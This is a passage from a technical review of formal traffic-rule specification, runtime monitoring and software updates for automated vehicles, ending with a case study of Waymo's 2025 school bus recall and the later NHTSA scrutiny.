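Each new rule can contradict an old one. The 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for Massachusetts or Singapore form 19,900 pairs to compare. Comparing pairs would still miss conflicts that arise only among three rules. A car behind the broken-down van can avoid crossing the line and keep its clearance by waiting, and it can satisfy either of the other two pairs of rules by squeezing past or by crossing the line, but it cannot satisfy all three rules at once. There are about 1.3 million such triples among 200 rules, too many for people to check by hand.

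*A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (Becker, 2025) automates the search for contradictions in these charts, which are formal drawings of requirements. Each chart is made of pictures in which the positions of symbols for vehicles, lane markings and obstacles express spatial relations such as "ahead in the same lane". The pictures can be joined into sequences, combined with "and", "or" and "not", and given time limits.

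Becker first defines what consistency should ideally mean, for a single chart and for a set of charts. Existing results in logic indicate that both definitions are undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every specification. Becker therefore introduces two weaker definitions that a program can decide. A set of charts that violates the weaker definition also violates the ideal one, but a set that passes may still contain a contradiction. Becker chose to risk missing contradictions rather than raise false warnings, because false warnings would waste the engineers' time, while a proof of consistency would be of little use during development, when the specification is incomplete anyway.

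The program translates the charts into problems for an SMT solver, a tool that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. It does this in two ways:

- The first uses only the charts and the underlying ontology. If no arrangement of objects satisfies the conditions, the described scenario is impossible.
- The second adds a simple model of how vehicles move. If the solver finds a solution, it provides a concrete scenario with trajectories, which proves that the described scenario is possible.

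A chart can pass the first check, which looks for contradictions, but fail the second, which searches for a trajectory. For example, it might be geometrically possible but require a car to stop from 50 km/h within a second, which takes a deceleration of about 14 m/s². An engineer then has to decide whether the requirement is wrong or the search was too limited.

Becker applied the method to German overtaking rules, a set of other traffic rules and part of the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The check needs no vehicle or driving data, so it is well suited to use when someone edits a rule. However, it covers only internal consistency. Like the reasoner in the crossing study, it cannot detect a missing rule. It also cannot detect that a court has changed the meaning of a word or that the planner does not follow the chart.

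### Returning untested situations to development

Developers need information from the road to find missing rules and untested cases. *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration of System Development* (Mauritz, 2019) uses the same monitoring program in simulation and in the vehicle, so that each can supply what the other lacks.

The program translates raw sensor values into a small vocabulary taken from the written requirements, then uses it to make two separate checks. The qualitative monitor checks whether the vehicle's behaviour satisfies the requirements in the current situation, and the quantitative monitor checks whether developers have tested that situation. For the second check, Mauritz "trains" the monitor during simulation by recording every abstract situation that occurs in the tests.

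If the behaviour on the road was wrong, developers correct the failure. If it was acceptable but the situation is not in the record, they fill the gap in their testing by building a new simulation from the logged data. In the method the thesis describes, they identify how one situation turned into the next, cut the recording into test scenarios, and vary the scenarios' parameters to produce individual test cases. Once the software passes these, the situation counts as tested.

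The usefulness of the record depends on how coarse its vocabulary is. For example, if the surroundings of a car are divided into eight zones, each of which is empty or contains a slower or a faster vehicle, there are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 situations, which simulation can plausibly cover. Distinguishing four kinds of weather raises the number to 26,244, and also distinguishing three types of vehicle raises it to 4 × 7<sup>8</sup>, or about 23 million. The coarse version treats a stopped school bus and a stopped delivery van as the same situation, so a test with the van would make the bus look tested. But almost everything on the road is new in the fine version, and the log is too long for anyone to process.

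Mauritz evaluated the approach on a motorway lane-change assistant, using recordings from test drives on German highways. In the first experiment, engineers wrote test cases by hand and ran them in simulation, which filled the record of tested situations. The monitor then examined random simulated traffic and the real recordings. In the second experiment, they built test cases from what the monitor had reported in the recordings, tested the assistant on them, and ran the monitor on the recordings again with the larger record.

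This design directly tests whether the loop closes, which few methods in this field do, but it is a less demanding test of whether the loop generalises. Situations taken from a recording should no longer be new when the monitor processes the same recording again. Counting unknown situations on roads that contributed nothing to the record would be more informative.

Researchers at the same university later called the pair of monitors a dependability cage. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) describe how both monitors write to a database. The qualitative monitor records violated requirements, and the quantitative monitor records novel situations. Developers use these entries to improve tests and training data. A warning can also trigger an immediate reaction such as emergency braking.

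The delivery vehicle they built contains only half of this. The project did not implement the quantitative monitor, so the vehicle kept no log of novel situations. The remaining monitor checked two requirements. The first was that the vehicle must not hit static obstacles, which a lidar detector checked within a zone that depended on speed and steering angle. The second was that the vehicle may drive only with valid camera images, which the monitor judged by a sharpness threshold. If either requirement was not met, the vehicle could stop and wait for a safety driver, who could drive it remotely or allow it to continue slowly with a smaller safety zone.

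Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the arrangement with a model car in a laboratory and a full-size vehicle on a test track. The tests show how a fleet could hand a blocked vehicle to a person, but they provide no evidence about novelty logging. Neither requirement comes from traffic law.

A log of novel situations has another limitation if its entries do not name the software version. The monitor classifies a situation as familiar if developers tested it with last month's planner, even if nobody has tested it with this month's. After retraining, developers would have to mark the whole record as untested until the new version has passed the same scenarios.

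### Running the same rules on every version

Repeating old scenarios is practical only if a program can check the results. In *Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation*, Klampfl and Wotawa (2024) used answer set programming to encode part of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, and had a program check these rules every 0.1 seconds. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which developers state rules and a solver finds the conclusions that follow from them.

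Small adaptors turn measurements into facts, so a speed reading becomes `speed(130)`. The rules then derive violations from these facts. For example, one rule reports a missing stopping manoeuvre if an object is in the lane, a collision is avoidable and the vehicle has not begun to stop. Each violation has its own name, so the output also gives the reason. Developers can add a rule without rewriting the others, which helps when a regulation changes.

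The rules still involve interpretation. The regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to conditions such as rain, and Klampfl and Wotawa treat slowing to 75% of the speed limit as sufficient, which is 97.5 km/h on an Austrian motorway. Their speeding rules also show how easily a document and a program can diverge. One version in the paper reports a violation only above the limit, while another also reports one at the limit. Another printed rule applies the country's general limit without an exception for signs, so a car at 135 km/h under a 140 km/h sign would break it. The unit tests include such signs and all 41 passed, so the code probably contains an exception that the printed rule omits.

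The main experiment varied 29 scenarios to obtain 977 and ran each with four experimental controllers from an open-source simulator, for a total of 3,908 runs. The table gives the number of violations, counted again at each 0.1-second step.

| Controller | Speeding | No stopping manoeuvre | No collision avoidance | Speed not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the regulation's performance requirements | 78 | 10,705 | 14,082 | 222,306 |
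| Based on its model of a human driver | 63 | 23,374 | 10,789 | 37,211 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 59 | 12,904 | 5,346 | 3,804 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 76 | 9,889 | 16,694 | 141,892 |

The first controller has by far the most violations in the last column, equivalent to about 23 seconds per run, although it is based on the same regulation as the rules. One reason may be that it implements the paragraph on avoiding collisions, while most of these violations concern the distance to the vehicle ahead. Two programs based on the same regulation can therefore give different results on whether a car complies with it.

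The two middle columns are less reliable because the controllers did not output whether they had started to stop or avoid a collision. The monitor treated them as if they had not, so it could record a violation at every step for a controller that was already braking. Engineers who want to monitor a requirement need to ensure early on that the planner outputs the information the requirement refers to.

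All the facts came from the simulator, so Klampfl and Wotawa assumed perfect perception. The results provide little evidence of how the monitor would perform on the road, but the method can already be used to compare releases. If a new version breaks a rule in a scenario that the old version handled correctly, developers learn this before the update reaches a vehicle.

### Frequent releases and safety evidence

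In DevOps, the people who develop a software system and those who operate it share one continuous cycle of releases and feedback. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on applying DevOps to automated driving and groups the difficulties into 11 clusters. The dilemma is that DevOps favours quick updates, while safety standards require analyses, reviews and independent assessments that take time.

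Several of the clusters are forms of drift. Companies usually agree on requirements before implementation and avoid changing them later because changes are expensive, whereas every DevOps cycle adds, alters or removes some. Engineers do safety analyses by hand and with separate methods, so the results can contradict each other and go out of date when the system changes. Architecture documents fall behind the code. Learned components make it harder to trace a problem to its source, so the review calls for traceability of models and datasets as well as requirements.

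Some researchers propose replacing detailed requirements with data. Developers would collect examples of pedestrians instead of describing what one looks like, then measure how well the trained model performs. Nouri and colleagues point out that nobody has yet explored replacing safety requirements this way, and that developers of learned perception still need requirements for the data. The same should apply to behaviour learned from recorded driving.

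The review also describes ways of testing a release under real conditions:

- In shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and plans, but another version drives. Developers examine the cases in which the plans differ.
- In canary testing, a small random group of users receives the new version first.
- In A/B testing, developers choose the groups by specific criteria and compare them.

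Shadow mode is the safest of these, because an unlawful plan has no effect on the road. Its weakness, as in open-loop tests, is that the traffic responds only to the version that is driving. The first divergence between the two plans can still reveal a violation, if someone recognises it among thousands of harmless differences. Monitors like the one by Klampfl and Wotawa could use formal traffic rules to sort these differences automatically.

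### Duties after release in UN and EU rules

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a lane-keeping system must obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, have a process for correcting the gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the approval authority. Nouri and colleagues add that the regulation requires auditors and assessors competent in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity standard ISO 21434.

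UN Regulation No. 156 of 2021 covers software updates. It requires manufacturers to have an audited process for updates, record which software each vehicle type contains, and determine before release whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the approval may need an extension. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires reports on vehicles in service and compliance with traffic rules.

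These duties make the manufacturer responsible for noticing changes in the law, because a vehicle that complied when it was approved can later break the law even if its software has not changed. They do not specify how the manufacturer should trace an amended paragraph to the affected code. The effects of updating a learned planner are also difficult to determine, because retraining it for one purpose can change its behaviour in other situations. Waymo's experience with school buses in the United States is an example of such a side effect.

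### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus that is displaying its stop signals must stop and remain stopped (Transportation Code section 545.066, cited in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). This rule is unusually easy to formalise because flashing red lights and an extended stop arm are much less open to interpretation than a pedestrian's intention.

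On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, past the crossing arm that keeps children clear of the vehicle, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA describes the event in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) and opened an investigation on 17 October. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 similar cases, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had corrected the software and would file a recall.

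Waymo explained the problem in the recall report it submitted on 10 December, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was supposed to wait for a school bus with active signals and to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. These two aims had not conflicted in this way until a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

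| Date (2025) | Event according to the recall report |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Release with the changed prediction method |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment of that release |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an update outside the normal schedule |
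| 5–17 November | All affected vehicles receive the update |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |

The report covers 3,067 vehicles and records no collisions and 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Installation of the update finished 56 days after the first known event, but began only six days after the committee's decision.

The software's criterion for when the vehicle was obstructing a bus had changed. The law had not, and neither, as far as the report shows, had the rule about school buses. In the terms used for temporal logic above, the meaning of a predicate changed while the formulas that used it stayed the same. A consistency check could have found the conflict beforehand, but only if somebody had written down both aims and allowed for a bus that is stopped and obstructed at once. Probably no release test combined these two conditions either,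 although the report does not describe Waymo's tests.

Gradual deployment would hardly have revealed the problem. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so 12 citations in roughly seven weeks correspond to one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a canary group of 1% of the fleet would have needed about 60 weeks to produce one citation on average. Violations would have occurred more often than that, since not every violation leads to a citation. Even so, a simulated bus with flashing lights would have tested the same behaviour in minutes.

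The November update changed the software so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo made other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which the recall report does not specify. The report does not mention any reversal of the change to the prediction method.

### Violations after the update

The school district reported further cases. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that, according to the district's lawyer, five of the 19 occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November giving assurances about software updates. The timing of those five does not prove that the update failed, because installation continued until 17 November and the cars involved may still have had the old version. However, The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three incidents after installation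 was complete. By late January the district's total had risen to 23, according to Education Week (2026).

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school. In this field's terms, this would have been a temporary restriction of the operational design domain, which takes effect at once and does not depend on finding the cause. A district spokesperson told Community Impact that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations" (*Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Waymo said it believed its November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

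Waymo and the district applied different criteria. Waymo compared its cars with people, who also pass school buses illegally, while the district and the state code require every vehicle to stop. Nouri and colleagues call the first kind of criterion a positive risk balance, usually stated in terms of crashes. It can help decide whether a fleet makes roads safer overall, but a car that breaks a traffic law less often than people do still does not conform to a specification that contains the law.

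One of the later events unfolded differently from the one in the recall report. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB, the car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the vehicle from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. The car then drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

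When the Board published its account of this sequence in March 2026, it had not determined the probable cause. Still, the sequence suggests that correcting the planner's priorities could not be enough. The new ranking applies to a bus with active signals, so it has no effect if the software, or a person whose answer the software accepts, wrongly decides that the signals are off. Preventing a repetition might require changes to the question and images sent to the assistant, the assistant's training, or the rule that lets one answer override what the car detected. A specification of the driving software alone would omit most of these.

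On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said it had completed the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query will assess the update and look for the causes of the later incidents, but it is not a finding that the update was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

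Saying that "most" incidents came after the software fix is less informative than it seems, particularly because the total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. If the count runs from mid-September 2025 to early November 2026, it covers about nine weeks before the update was complete and almost 51 weeks afterwards. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 85% of the incidents would fall in the second period. If the share were 60%, the weekly rate would have dropped by nearly three quarters, and if it were 95%, the rate would have more than tripled. School holidays, a changing fleet and better reporting would also alter these figures.

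To tell whether the update worked, the regulator needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after it, and the cause of each violation. Waymo's monitoring may already contain the encounter counts, since the company noticed the original problem when the rate of such events rose. The causes are harder to establish because the bus's camera shows the same thing whether the car believes it is obstructing the bus, overlooks the flashing lights or follows a remote assistant's wrong answer. Developers can distinguish these cases only if the software stored the facts, the ranking and any outside advice behind its decision.
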